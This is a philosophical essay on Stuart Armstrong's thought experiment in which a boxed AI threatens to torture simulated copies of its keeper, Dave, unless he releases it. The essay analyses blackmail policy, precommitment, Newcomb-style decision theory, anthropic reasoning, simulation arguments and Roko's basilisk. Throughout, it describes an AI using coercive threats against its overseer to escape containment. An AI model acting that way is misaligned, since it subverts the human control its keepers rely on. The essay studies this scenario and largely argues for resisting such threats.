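Yudkowsky made this argument in a comment on Armstrong's post. He wrote that he always presses the "Reset" button in situations like this, and so will never find himself in one. Wei Dai objected in the same discussion that pressing the button might not save the copies, because the AI could say it had already simulated Dave's decision and either tortured or spared them. Yudkowsky accepted this in a note added to his comment, saying he doesn't expect to stop the torture by being quick. He explained that pressing the button harms the AI, so an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would see no point in making the threat.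 Vice also suggests that a policy of ignoring certain kinds of blackmail may be the best defence.

For this to work, refusing only has to make the threat less likely. Suppose the AI always threatens people who would give in, and let *r* be the chance that it threatens a known refuser anyway. Someone who chooses a policy in advance, and cares about everyone, should expect a harm of L from giving in and a harm of *r* × N × T from refusing. Refusing is better when

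*r* < L/(N × T).

With a million copies and L equal to 100,000 × T, refusing is better if *r* is below 0.1, which means that Dave's refusal must prevent the threat more than nine times in ten. So Dave may do better to be someone who refuses, even though, by the earlier calculation, he should give in once the AI has threatened him.

| Number of copies | Refusing is better if *r* is below |
|---|---|
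| 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001 |

This result depends on N but not on Dave's credence that he is a copy. If the AI never threatens refusers (*r* = 0), Dave should refuse however many copies it could make. If *r* is 0.001, the AI can make refusing the worse policy by threatening more than a hundred million copies. The advice to refuse whatever the odds is therefore correct only if *r* is zero or falls fast enough as N rises.

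*r* may not be very small, because the AI in Armstrong's story makes its threat as Dave is about to leave, when it has little to lose. If it would lose only a thousandth as much from a failed threat as it would gain by escaping, it should threaten anyone who has more than about one chance in a thousand of giving in. Dave could deter it only by being extremely reliable in refusing. This is a good reason to press the reset button and not just walk away, since an AI that might otherwise have had other chances to escape would then lose much more from a failed threat.

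An AI that doesn't know Dave well enough to predict his answer probably can't make exact copies of him either. One commenter replying to Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could instead simulate people who are much like Yudkowsky but wouldn't press the button. The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky would then have little reason to think he was one of them, though he might still care what happened to them.

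Yudkowsky's general rule was to ignore blackmail but respond to offers that would benefit both sides. He said that this seemed obviously right, but that he didn't know how to derive it. The rule can be hard to apply because the same offer can be blackmail or a fair trade, depending on the AI's motive. Suppose an AI is already torturing a billion beings and offers to stop if Dave frees it. One commenter thought Dave should refuse if the AI had started in order to blackmail him, but accept if it tortures people because it enjoys it, since both would then gain from the deal. Another pointed out that an AI could have made itself enjoy torture long ago to have something to bargain with. Armstrong's case is simpler, because his AI has no interest in torturing anyone except as a way to get out.

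### Who commits first

Once Dave has refused, torturing the copies uses computing time and doesn't get the AI out, so he might expect the AI not to do it. To make the threat believable, the AI needs a precommitment, which means binding itself in advance to a response so that others can take this into account.

People commit to refusing in order to discourage blackmail. One commenter argued that this policy could fail against an AI that has already bound itself to threaten everyone and punish every refusal, whatever commitments people have made. For that AI, *r* is 1, so Dave's policy doesn't discourage it, and if he refuses, both sides lose. The commenter concluded that the advantage goes to whoever first makes a commitment known, so anyone who expects to blackmail people should announce now that they will ignore commitments to refuse.

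But Dave can announce that he will ignore any such announcement. Either side can always add another step, so the argument doesn't favour the blackmailer. A more useful question is which commitments the other side can see before it chooses, because a commitment can't influence someone who doesn't know about it.

Another commenter asked why anyone would check a blackmailer's commitment. Dave would be better off if the AI couldn't bind itself, so he has no reason to help it prove that it has done so. He might not understand the proof, the AI might have hidden a flaw in it, and he can decline to look. Someone replied that the AI may already have bound itself to carry out the threat against anyone who declines to look. The first commenter answered that Dave would then have to find out about that commitment too, and asked why he should believe in it any more than in its opposite.

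*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes how early writing on AI safety often assumed that AI systems could check one another's source code, or have a trusted third party check it. Two such systems might each see what the other was committed to. In Dave's case, the AI can simulate him and learn that he will refuse, without any help from him, but he has no way to simulate the AI. His commitment can therefore influence the AI's decision, but the AI's commitment can influence him only if he takes its word for it.

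Dave loses this advantage in Armstrong's variation, where he knows the AI is trustworthy and would have to believe it had bound itself if it told him so. But the AI would have taken a risk by binding itself before it knew how he would answer. That could be a good gamble if most keepers give in, but it is a bad one if nearly all of them refuse and reset the machine. A policy of refusal therefore protects Dave better if other people are known to follow it too.

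### After the threat has arrived

Suppose Dave had never thought about this before the AI threatened him. His refusal can no longer prevent the threat. With a million copies and L at 100,000 × T, refusing now leads to a harm of 1,000,000 × T, and giving in leads to a tenth of that. If *r* was 0.05, the expected harm of being a refuser was only 50,000 × T. But that average includes the nineteen cases in twenty in which the AI leaves a refuser alone, and Dave now knows he isn't in one.

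Decision theorists disagree about a similar case called Newcomb's problem. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) gives a version in which you can take either an opaque box alone, or that box together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already guessed your choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the guess was that you would take it alone, and nothing if the guess was that you would take both. Causal decision theory favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually get the million.

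Refusing the AI resembles taking one box, since you benefit from either policy when someone else predicts that you will follow it. But Dave's choice is harder because he already knows that the AI has threatened him, whereas in Newcomb's problem you don't know whether the opaque box is empty. If he refuses, he is more like someone who can see that the box is empty and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

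Under updateless decision theory, which Armstrong treats as a more general form of his own theory, Dave should refuse if that was the best policy before he knew whether the AI would threaten him. Armstrong assumes that people can commit their future selves, for instance by making a public promise or by deciding to be consistent. Dave did neither, but he may not have needed to, because the AI's prediction depends on what he would actually do. If he would refuse even now, he has had the same protection all along that a commitment would have given him.

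This is a good reason to want to be such a person. It less clearly gives Dave a reason to refuse once the protection has failed. A causal decision theorist would say he should have made himself a refuser if he could, but should now give in if he still can. I think the policy argument is much stronger as advice to people who may one day guard an AI than to someone already sitting in front of one.

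Refusing might still do some good, because to find out how Dave would answer, the AI may have to run a trial in which a copy of him hears the threat. Yudkowsky's claim that he would never find himself in this situation is not quite right, since a simulation of him might. If Dave is the copy in such a trial, his refusal stops the AI from threatening the original. And if he is sure that he will refuse, he has some reason to think he is in a trial, because an AI that predicted him well would not threaten the original. He can't be sure that the AI will treat the copy kindly after the trial, but it has no obvious reason to torture him.

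### Whether a copy's answer makes any difference

Some readers of Armstrong's post thought Dave could refuse for a simpler reason, which is that he seems to have nothing to gain by giving in. If he is a copy, he can't let the AI out, so his answer makes no difference, and if he is the original, the AI can't torture him.

But the AI punishes each copy for that copy's own answer, so a copy who refuses brings torture on himself. The readers argued more convincingly that the AI achieves nothing by punishing someone for failing to open a box he couldn't have opened. This gives Dave another reason to doubt the threat if the AI hasn't bound itself to carry it out.

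If a copy gives in, the original has probably let the AI out, because the copies and the original answer alike. An evidential decision theorist who cares about the world outside would also count this against giving in, but a causal decision theorist would not, because the copy's answer doesn't cause the escape.

Whichever side of this disagreement is right, a Dave who cares about everyone should give in when N × T is larger than L. If he considers only what his own answer causes, refusing has an N in N+1 chance of bringing torture on himself, and giving in has a 1 in N+1 chance of causing L. If he treats his answer as everyone's answer, he compares N cases of torture with L.

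### When the copies cannot save themselves

Paul Almond, who defended a qualified form of evidential decision theory in two 2010 essays, suggested a different threat on which the theories do disagree. In this version, the AI says that unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million simulated beings, put each of them in a conversation like this one, and torture them all regardless of what they say.

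Suppose first that these beings are exact copies of Dave, who answer as he does. If he says no, the original said no and the copies exist, so he is almost certainly one of them. If he says yes, the original said yes and the AI made no copies, so he must be the original. Saying yes is therefore strong evidence that he won't be tortured, and if he fears torture more than the AI's escape, he should say yes according to evidential decision theory.

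Under causal decision theory, a selfish Dave should refuse, because his answer can't turn him from a copy into the original. If he is a copy, the AI will torture him whatever he answers. If he is the original, he is safe from torture, and saying yes would only let the AI out.

Even an evidential decision theorist has less reason to give in to this threat than to Armstrong's. If a selfish Dave says yes, he learns that he is the original and has just released the AI, so he must count the full loss L. If he says no, his expected loss is N/(N+1) × T. He should therefore give in only if the torture would be at least slightly worse for him than the escape. With L at 100,000 × T he should refuse, and the AI can't change this by threatening to make more copies.

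The variation makes little difference if Dave cares equally about everyone. If the original refuses, he causes N people to suffer, and if he gives in, he causes harm L. Under both theories, Dave should compare N × T with L, as he would if the AI were holding ordinary hostages.

Almond thought his version made the threat more serious, because the AI would no longer need to scan anyone's brain. The simulated beings could be quite unlike the original, even members of a different species. But if they are, Dave may learn very little from his own answer about what the original said.

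Suppose the original is equally likely to say yes or no. If he says no, the AI creates a million beings, half of whom say yes for reasons of their own. On the self-indication assumption, anyone who says yes should put the odds against being the original at 500,000 to 1. Anyone who says no should give the same odds, so saying yes gives you no more reason than saying no to think you are the original.

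The self-sampling assumption gives a very different result if the reference class is everyone who hears the threat. Someone who says yes should then have a credence of 2/3 that he is the original, and someone who says no should have a credence of about two in a million. The threat to create strangers therefore depends on a disputed rule about credences, unlike the threat to create exact copies. Almond acknowledged that he had not addressed how to weight different observers.

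Lewis complained that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", like an ostrich that would rather not know about a danger. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about the theory but wrong to rely on Newcomb's problem, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box. Almond's threat looks like a better example for Lewis. If a selfish Dave says yes to learn that he is the original, he does nothing to protect himself from torture, because the original was never in danger.

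## How likely it is that the copies exist

Dave has only the AI's word that it has made any copies. If he doubts that they exist, he should be less confident that he is one of them. Some people conclude that his chance of being the original is not small, however many copies the AI claims to have made. Elga's indifference principle can't settle whether they are right, because it applies only to how Dave should divide his credence among the people in one possible world, not between a world with copies and a world without them.

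### Two formulas

Let q be the probability that an engineer outside the machine would assign to the claim that the copies exist. She has heard the threat and knows as much about the AI as Dave does, but has no reason to wonder whether she is a copy herself.

Dave could simply adopt her figure. With probability 1 − q there are no copies, and he is certainly the original. With probability q there are N copies, and by Elga's principle he then has a 1/(N+1) chance of being the original. Altogether,

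credence of being the original = (1 − q) + q/(N+1).

This never falls below 1 − q, however large N becomes. Dave gets this result from the self-sampling assumption if he treats himself as a random draw from a reference class that contains only people in exactly his state. Any draw from that class is someone in his state, whether the class has one member or a million, so being in that state gives him no evidence about whether there are copies.

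The self-indication assumption gives more weight to worlds with more people Dave could be, so he multiplies the engineer's probability for each world by the number of people there who are in his state.

| | Engineer's probability | People in Dave's state | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 1 − q | 1 | 1 − q |
| N copies | q | N + 1 | q(N + 1) |

The products add up to 1 + qN. Each world contains exactly one original, so the original's share of that total is (1 − q) + q, which is 1. Dividing the share by the total gives

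credence of being the original = 1/(1 + qN).

If q is 1, both formulas give 1/(N+1), as they should. They differ enormously when q is small and N is large. These are the results for q = 0.001:

| Number of copies | Self-sampling formula | Self-indication formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

With a million copies, Dave is either almost certainly the original or almost certainly a copy, even though he and the engineer agree that the AI is probably lying.

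What a selfish Dave should do can also depend on the formula. When he believed the AI, he gave in if N × T was larger than L. Under the self-indication formula, he gives in if q × N × T is larger than L. If the AI's escape would be 100,000 times as bad for him as the torture, he now gives in only if N is more than a hundred million. Under the self-sampling formula, no number of copies is enough, because his credence that he is a copy can't exceed 0.001. He would give in only if the torture were about a thousand times worse for him than the escape.

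If Dave cares equally about everyone, he doesn't have to choose between the formulas. The expected harm is q × N × T if he and any copies all refuse, and L if they all give in. This is the same comparison that a selfish man makes if he accepts the self-indication assumption.

### What speaks for each assumption

The self-sampling formula fits the view that Dave has learnt nothing from finding himself at the terminal, since the original would be there whether or not the AI made copies. It is hard to see why he should be more confident than the engineer that the copies exist just because there would be many of them if they did.

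But the formula works only with a very narrow reference class. Suppose Dave treats himself as a random draw from everyone alive, including eight billion people who have never heard of the AI. One person in eight billion is in his state if there are no copies, compared with about one in eight thousand if there are a million. Being in that state is therefore strong evidence that the copies exist, and his chance of being the original drops to about 0.001, as it does under the self-indication assumption. Anyone who relies on the floor of 1 − q has to explain why the class should exclude everyone else.

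Wider reference classes also lead to the doomsday argument, a well-known puzzle about how long humanity will last. Nick Bostrom illustrates the reasoning with two urns in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, an interview with Sean Carroll on Preposterous Universe. One urn holds ten numbered balls and the other holds a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, and you draw ball number seven. The ten-ball urn is now about 99.999% likely, since you are far more likely to draw a seven from it. Similarly, if you are a random draw from all the people who will ever live, your place fairly early in the sequence suggests that there won't be very many.

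The self-indication assumption cancels this argument. If the balls are people, the larger population starts with 100,000 times as much credence, because it contains 100,000 times as many people you could be. Finding that you are number seven is 100,000 times less likely in the larger population, so the two populations end up equally likely again.

The self-indication formula also explains better what should happen if Dave learns who he is. Suppose the engineer proves to him that he is the original. Under the self-indication formula, his credence that copies exist returns to 0.001, the same as the engineer's. Under the self-sampling formula, it drops to about one in a billion, because he would almost certainly have been a copy if there were any. His credence is then a million times lower than the engineer's, even though they have the same information.

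Another argument for the self-indication formula uses only Elga's principle. In a large enough universe, a thousand identical Daves could each hear the same threat from a different AI, with exactly one of those AIs having made a million copies. The originals and copies all live in the same world, so by Elga's principle each should give equal credence to being any of them. There are 1,000 originals and 1,000,000 copies, so each Dave's chance of being an original is about 0.001. Someone who prefers the self-sampling formula has to say that a solitary Dave can be 99.9% sure he is the original, but would lose nearly all of that confidence if he heard about 999 others on distant planets.

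The main objection to the self-indication assumption is that it makes people too confident that the world is large. In Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, physicists are about to test two theories that their evidence supports equally well. One theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother with the test, since the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely. Most people think the philosopher should wait for the result. Dave would be in a similar position, since he would be 99.9% sure that the copies exist, while the engineer, who has examined the machine, is 99.9% sure that they don't.

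Both assumptions have strange results, so Dave can't safely rely on the floor of 1 − q. Under the self-indication assumption, if the threat involves a million copies, he is more likely than not to be the original only if q is below one in a million.

### Evidence from inside the simulation

Dave bases his estimate of q on what he knows about computers, brains and this particular machine. If he is a copy, all of that knowledge came with the simulation. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* raises this difficulty for people who wonder whether our whole world is simulated. Our discoveries about computing power directly concern the resources inside our own world, which may differ from those of any computer simulating it. Dave also has to worry that an AI that wants its copies to give in has a reason to supply them with memories of how powerful such AIs are.

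One objection is that this makes the argument defeat itself, because the more Dave suspects he is a copy, the less he can trust his reasons for suspecting it. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, answers a similar objection by noting that if we are in a simulation, the world outside it must be one where simulations are possible, and if we aren't, we can take our evidence about computers at face value. Likewise, if Dave is a copy, the AI can obviously make copies, even if everything he remembers about its hardware is false. But Dave still needs another way to decide how much credence to give each possibility.

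Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, shows how to get one. He starts by supposing that you are not in a simulation. On that supposition, your evidence about computers is as good as it seems, so you can use it to estimate how many simulated people there are for every unsimulated one. You should average over the possibilities, weighting each ratio by its probability. Thomas proves that

odds of being simulated ≥ expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, supposing that you are unsimulated.

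In his example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people and a 10% chance that there are a hundred for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The odds that you are simulated are also at least 10 to 1. Suppose the possibility that simulations exist and you are outside them has a weight of 1. The possibility that there are none then has a weight of 9, since it is nine times as likely if you are unsimulated. By a principle of indifference, the possibility that simulations exist and you are in one has a weight of 100. The odds are therefore 100 to 9 + 1, or 10 to 1. So you should think you are probably simulated, even though there are probably no simulations if you are unsimulated.

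The proof also shows that the two formulas differ over how probable the copies are if Dave is the original. Suppose that, *if he is the original*, Dave gives a probability of 0.001 to the existence of a million copies. The expected ratio is then 1,000 copies to one original, so the odds are at least 1,000 to 1 that he is a copy, which is the self-indication result. A defender of the self-sampling formula accepts Thomas's inequality but takes 0.001 to be Dave's credence in the copies before he supposes anything about who he is. Once Dave supposes that he is the original, that credence falls to one in a billion, and the expected ratio falls to 0.001 copies to one original.

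Thomas's approach is more natural if Dave's estimate comes from inspecting the machine, because that evidence is reliable only if he is outside it. But the proof doesn't require anyone to start from that estimate. Someone who is more certain of being the original than of any fact about computers can start from that certainty instead and conclude that the copies are even less likely than they looked.

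Thomas also rejects the common idea that discovering simulations must make it more likely that you are in one. Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have claimed that finding a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds should make you confident that you are simulated. Thomas replies that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. If an unsimulated civilisation simulates 100 worlds, and each of those simulates 100 more, then 10,000 of the 10,101 worlds contain no simulations.

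If all those worlds have the same population, the odds that you are in a simulated one start at 10,100 to 1. Finding the laboratory rules out the 10,000 worlds that contain no simulations, leaving 100 simulated worlds and one unsimulated one. The odds fall to 100 to 1, so you are still probably simulated. If all you have seen is a room of humming computers, that is evidence of being in a simulation only if people in simulations are more likely than others to see such rooms.

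Thomas allows in a footnote that things may be different if the simulations contain duplicates of you, because you would then be in Dr Evil's position. So if the engineer showed Dave a million simulated strangers in the machine, he would have no particular reason to worry, but he should worry if they were a million Daves looking at the same screen.

### What the threat itself shows

An AI can claim to have made a million copies of Dave without having made any. Such an AI has as much reason to seek release as one that has made them. If the two are equally likely to make the threat, hearing it shouldn't change Dave's belief about whether the copies exist.

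The AI can claim a billion copies as easily as a million. Under the self-indication formula, the larger claim strengthens its threat unless Dave's credence falls at least in proportion to the number of copies. If he gives a probability of 0.001 to a million copies, he has to give no more than 0.000001 to a billion. He has some reason to lower his credence, since more copies need more computing power, but no obvious reason to lower it that much.

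For the copies to exist, the AI must know enough about Dave, have enough computing power, and produce copies that feel something. If Dave gave each condition a one in ten chance, and the conditions were independent, q would be at most 0.001. They are probably not independent, because an AI that could reconstruct Dave from very little evidence might also be able to simulate him with little computing power.

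### Copying a man from a conversation

Dave has typed a few hundred words at most, and many other people could have typed the same ones. Nobody could tell from them what his childhood kitchen looked like. An AI might do better with more material. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, consider an AI that could build a detailed and accurate model of someone's inner thoughts and personality from their public behaviour, and suggest that it might invade that person's privacy just by thinking. But even a very good model of how Dave thinks would not contain most of what he remembers.

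If the AI simulated only some people and made up the rest of the world, it would still need a source for their memories of everyone else. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers 2024) uses the example of a long video call with a friend. If you remember having one yesterday, something had to produce the friend's half of the conversation, and Chalmers thinks that would require something close to a full simulation of the friend. The friend has friends too, so simulating one city would soon require simulating most of the planet.

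Chalmers makes an exception for what he calls tiny simulations, such as one of a person alone in a room thinking about philosophy for a few minutes. Someone who has just woken up, with a vague sense of having lived a life, doesn't need many memories, and the simulation could end before he tries to recall them. Dave's five minutes at a terminal are not much longer. Dave could try to test whether he is in a tiny simulation by recalling details about people he knows. If he can, that is some evidence that he isn't in one, unless the AI is also interfering with his judgement of how well he is doing. Chalmers treats that kind of mind control as a separate sceptical problem, which can arise with or without a simulation.

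If the AI knew too little about Dave, it couldn't make exact copies of him, but it might not need them. Suppose it invents a million keepers, each with a different past as detailed as Dave's. Each would remember a particular life, just as he does. If Dave argued that he must be the original because the AI couldn't have known about his childhood kitchen, each invented keeper could make the same argument about a kitchen that never existed.

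Elga's principle doesn't apply here, because the keepers' experiences differ. Thomas's argument could still apply, since it compares everyone in a broad reference class and requires only that the rest of your evidence has little bearing on whether you are simulated. He thinks details like your name and address have no bearing on it. For Dave, the class might be all keepers who have just heard this threat. Dave can block the argument from exact duplicates by objecting that the AI doesn't know him well enough to copy him. To block Thomas's argument as well, he also has to doubt that the AI could invent convincing lives.

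### Computing power and flaws

Suppose it takes 10¹⁵ operations to simulate one second of Dave's brain, and the AI's computer can do 10¹⁸ operations a second. Running a million copies through the same five minutes would take about three and a half days. Torturing all of them for a thousand subjective years would take about a million years. If the brain estimate were wrong, both times would change in proportion, but the torture would still take about a hundred million times as long as the five-minute run.

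An AI with limited computing power could therefore run the conversation and leave out the torture. Dave's credence that he is a copy depends only on whether copies are having this conversation, so it could reasonably be much higher than his credence that the AI will carry out its threat. When calculating what to do, he would then have to reduce T by the chance that the torture never happens.

Simulating the surroundings needn't take much computation. In his FAQ, Bostrom says that a simulation needs only enough detail to seem real to the people inside it. It can leave out very small or distant things and fill in others when someone looks. He says that critics who assume a fully detailed universe, such as Vazza in a 2025 manuscript on astrophysical limits, miss the point. A windowless room with a terminal would be easy to simulate this way.

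*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives a more unusual reason to expect few simulations. A civilisation can't rule out that it is itself simulated. If it is, running simulations might overload the computer that runs its world, or prompt whoever controls that computer to switch it off. Civilisations that want to survive therefore have a reason not to run any. The argument concerns simulations of whole worlds whose inhabitants could go on to build their own, so it applies much less to an AI that wants to simulate one man in one room.

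Dave might notice a flaw in the simulation, though Bostrom expects advanced simulators to prevent such anomalies or to edit the memory of anyone who noticed one. Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation*, by Chalmers, describes a flaw from the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, whose simulators included only Southern California. When the hero tries to drive to Nevada, he passes "road closed" signs, and then the mountains turn into thin green lines. Dave could do a similar check by opening the door to see whether there is a corridor.

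Dave's failure to find a flaw is evidence that he is the original only to the extent that copies would have found one. Suppose nine in ten copies notice a flaw. If Dave notices none, he can rule out being one of those, which leaves 100,000 copies in his position. With q at 0.001, his chance of being the original under the self-indication formula rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. For that chance to reach one half, 999 in every 1,000 copies would have to notice a flaw.

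Some differences between an original and a copy would be impossible to feel. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has asked how precisely a simulation would have to reproduce the timing of events in the brain. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, so any neuron could easily have fired a tiny fraction of a second later, and the person would still have behaved like a human being. His reply is about simulating some possible human, whereas the AI claims to have simulated Dave in particular. But if noise of that size makes no difference to what Dave experiences, a copy with different noise could still be indistinguishable from him.

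### Whether the copies would feel anything

Godfrey-Smith also doubts that simulations would be conscious. According to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith thinks felt experience may depend on specifically biological processes, such as the electrical oscillations produced by ions moving across the membranes of neurons. A computer could represent these oscillations without having any. Chalmers answers that the parts of a running computer affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the pattern of the oscillations as well as describe it. Whether reproducing the pattern is enough for consciousness remains in dispute.

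Chalmers thinks a simulated brain could be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. If consciousness depended on biology, it would presumably fade during the replacement, yet the person would still behave normally and not complain. Chalmers finds this hard to believe. Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone could replace neurons in this way without changing the person's behaviour. Chalmers accepts that Godfrey-Smith's view is a serious possibility, and thinks Godfrey-Smith seems to accept the same about his. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

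If simulated brains feel nothing, Dave is not one of them, because he is having experiences as he reads the AI's message. An unconscious copy would still type that it was conscious, so the engineer couldn't use its answers to find out whether it was. Dave can rely on direct knowledge of his own consciousness instead of on what he types. Some philosophers doubt that people have this kind of knowledge, and they will find the argument less convincing, because the copy's brain goes through the same steps as Dave's before announcing the same conclusion.

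Dave should therefore count only conscious copies when he estimates q. How much this raises his chance of being the original depends on the formula. Suppose he is sure the AI is running a million copies but thinks it 50% likely that they are conscious. His chance of being the original is just over 0.5 under the self-sampling formula. Under the self-indication formula, it is about two in a million, up from one in a million if he were sure the copies were conscious.

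The probability also depends on how the copies are counted. If a million runs of the same program produced only one stream of experience, they would count as one extra person, and Dave's chance of being the original would be 1/2 even if he believed everything the AI told him. Bostrom and Shulman suggest instead that, other things being equal, running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. The N/(N+1) figure depends on that view or something close to it.

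### Credences that we live in a simulation

Some philosophers have published probabilities for the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our whole world is a computer simulation, and one might apply these to Dave. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) quotes Chalmers's book *Reality+* as putting the probability at "at least 25 percent or so" and remarks that a number that large should surely affect practical decisions. Godfrey-Smith doesn't take the hypothesis seriously as a view of our actual situation. Schwitzgebel quotes the same figure and gives his own credence as about 0.1% to 1%.

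Bostrom no longer gives a number for the chance that we are in a simulation. In the FAQ he assigns it a "substantial probability" and says that a specific figure could suggest more precision than he has. People often attribute a figure of 20% to him, which *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* traces to something he published in 2005. His argument supports only the conclusion that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run such simulations, advanced civilisations hardly ever run them, or we are almost certainly in one. Thomas reads him as having roughly a 1/3 credence that simulated people greatly outnumber the rest.

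These credences cover every kind of simulation, so none of them is the probability of being a copy that an AI made to punish. Most of the people in the simulations that Bostrom and Chalmers discuss would not be duplicates of anybody. Chalmers expects simulators to be interested mainly in science and prediction, for which they would want large simulations containing billions of people. He calculates that even if there were a million tiny simulations for every large one, people in large simulations would outnumber those in tiny ones by about a thousand to one.

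On those numbers, someone who gives the simulation hypothesis 25% should give only about 0.025% to being in a tiny simulation. Chalmers is tentative about this and would allow at least a one in ten chance that, if we are simulated, our simulation is small. That would raise the figure to at least 2.5%. Only part of that probability would go to simulations made to carry out a threat. These figures are also for people who haven't been threatened, so Dave would still have to account for what the AI has told him.

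Dave could also live in a simulation without being one of the AI's copies. If his whole world is simulated, the AI in its box is part of that world, and Dave at the terminal is still the person it copied. He can still let it out, and it still can't torture him for refusing.

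## A future AI that has made no threat

Dave hears the AI make its threat, but Roko's basilisk is an argument about an AI that could put pressure on people before anyone has built it. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. Readers named it after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put you in danger.

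Roko imagined a superintelligent AI that wants what is best for humanity. It would want to exist as early as possible, so it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and didn't give all their spare money to reducing them, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more. In the best-known version, a future AI punishes everyone who knew it was possible and did not help create it.

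According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article in LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Roko had mentioned that the idea gave one person terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky didn't want others to have them. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some variant might work, and saw no benefit in anyone reading about it. The ban made the idea famous, and other websites inferred that LessWrong's users believed it, but most of them rejected it, as *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out. Roko also wasn't trying to recruit people to build such an AI, since he thought his argument was a reason never to build one.

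Some people still find the idea distressing. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that LessWrong's moderators hear from a worried new user about once a month, and that explanations rarely help because the person can always think of another variation. The post recommends sleep, exercise and time with friends over more study of the argument. Its author is fairly confident that such threats don't work on human beings, and knows about a hundred people who take the underlying ideas seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

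### Why an AI would punish anyone

By the time the AI exists, people have either helped to create it or not. Punishing them can't change that, and it takes computing power that the AI could use for something else. Commenters made this objection to Roko at the time, and Yudkowsky later called it the most blatant obstacle to the idea.

Roko's answer came from decision theory. The wiki article explains it with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, an AI that will exist later. Suppose Alice knows Bob's program exactly and can see that he will do things she hates unless she leaves him a large sum of money. She then has a reason to pay before he exists. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't punish her, because her choice would be in the past, and Alice could see this in his program. But Bob might treat his decision as linked to Alice's prediction of it, which could give him a reason to punish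 her, since she pays only if she predicts that he would punish her for not paying.

This works only if Alice knows a great deal about Bob. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even on purpose. People who don't know the AI's program can only guess what it will do, and the AI gains nothing by proving them right. It would do best if they believed in the punishment and it then didn't carry it out. Even if Alice did know Bob's program, Bob would have nothing to gain if she had a firm policy of refusing.

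The story involves copies because an AI can't punish people who died before it was built. *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020) summarizes the threat as cloning you and torturing your clone. *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans*, whose author takes the danger seriously, describes how the AI might choose whom to simulate. The AI could search the internet for people who had considered the idea and defied it. It could also simulate average human minds thinking the same thoughts, or whole classes of people and aliens who might be in a similar position.

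Only the internet search targets particular people, and the AI would learn even less about a dead person's memories from old web pages than it learns about Dave's from a conversation at a terminal. The other methods would mostly produce strangers. But someone who doesn't care what happens to strangers might still wonder whether she is one of the simulated people.

### The thought as evidence

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a version of the argument that needs no bargain with an AI. A woman asks herself whether she should do everything she can to bring about the simulation of someone who is asking this same question and will suffer horribly if he answers no. If she answers no, she may find that she is such a person, simulated by someone who answered yes. Unlike Dave, whose AI told him about the copies, she has received no message, and her only evidence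 is that she is thinking about the question.

The author compares two hypotheses. On one, the world is as it appears, with about 7 billion people, and perhaps one in 10,000 of them has asked the question. On the other, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations of people asking it. If the woman applies the self-sampling assumption to everyone who exists, then

- in the ordinary world, the probability that she would be asking the question is 0.0001
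- in the simulated world, it is about 1.

The second number is 10,000 times the first, so by Bayes' theorem, asking the question should multiply her odds of being in the simulated world by 10,000.

The author calls this very clear evidence for the simulated world, but her new credence also depends on her prior. The evidence multiplies her odds by 10,000, so if her prior credence was one in a million, her new odds are about 0.000001 × 10,000, or 1 to 100, a credence of about 1%.

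| Prior credence in the simulated world | Credence after noticing the thought |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% |

The post gives no prior, and it would be hard to work one out with much confidence. The simulated world requires that somebody acquires enormous computing power, that this person answered yes, and that such simulations come to outnumber everyone else. If the woman gives each of these a one-in-a-thousand chance, given the ones before it, her prior is one in a billion. Somebody else could reasonably arrive at a prior a thousand times larger. Even a 1% chance of torture would be serious, so she needs a better answer than a small prior.

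### Whom to count

The factor of 10,000 also depends on the reference class, which in the post is everyone alive. If the woman counts only people asking this question, she is certain to be asking it in either world, so the factor is 1 and her credence stays at one in a million.

She could also count hours of experience instead of people. Suppose that everyone who asks the question spends one hour on it, out of about 400,000 waking hours in a lifetime. In the ordinary world, a random waking hour has a 1 in 4 billion chance of being one of these. If each simulation consists only of that hour, the factor is 4 billion, and she should be almost certain that she is simulated.

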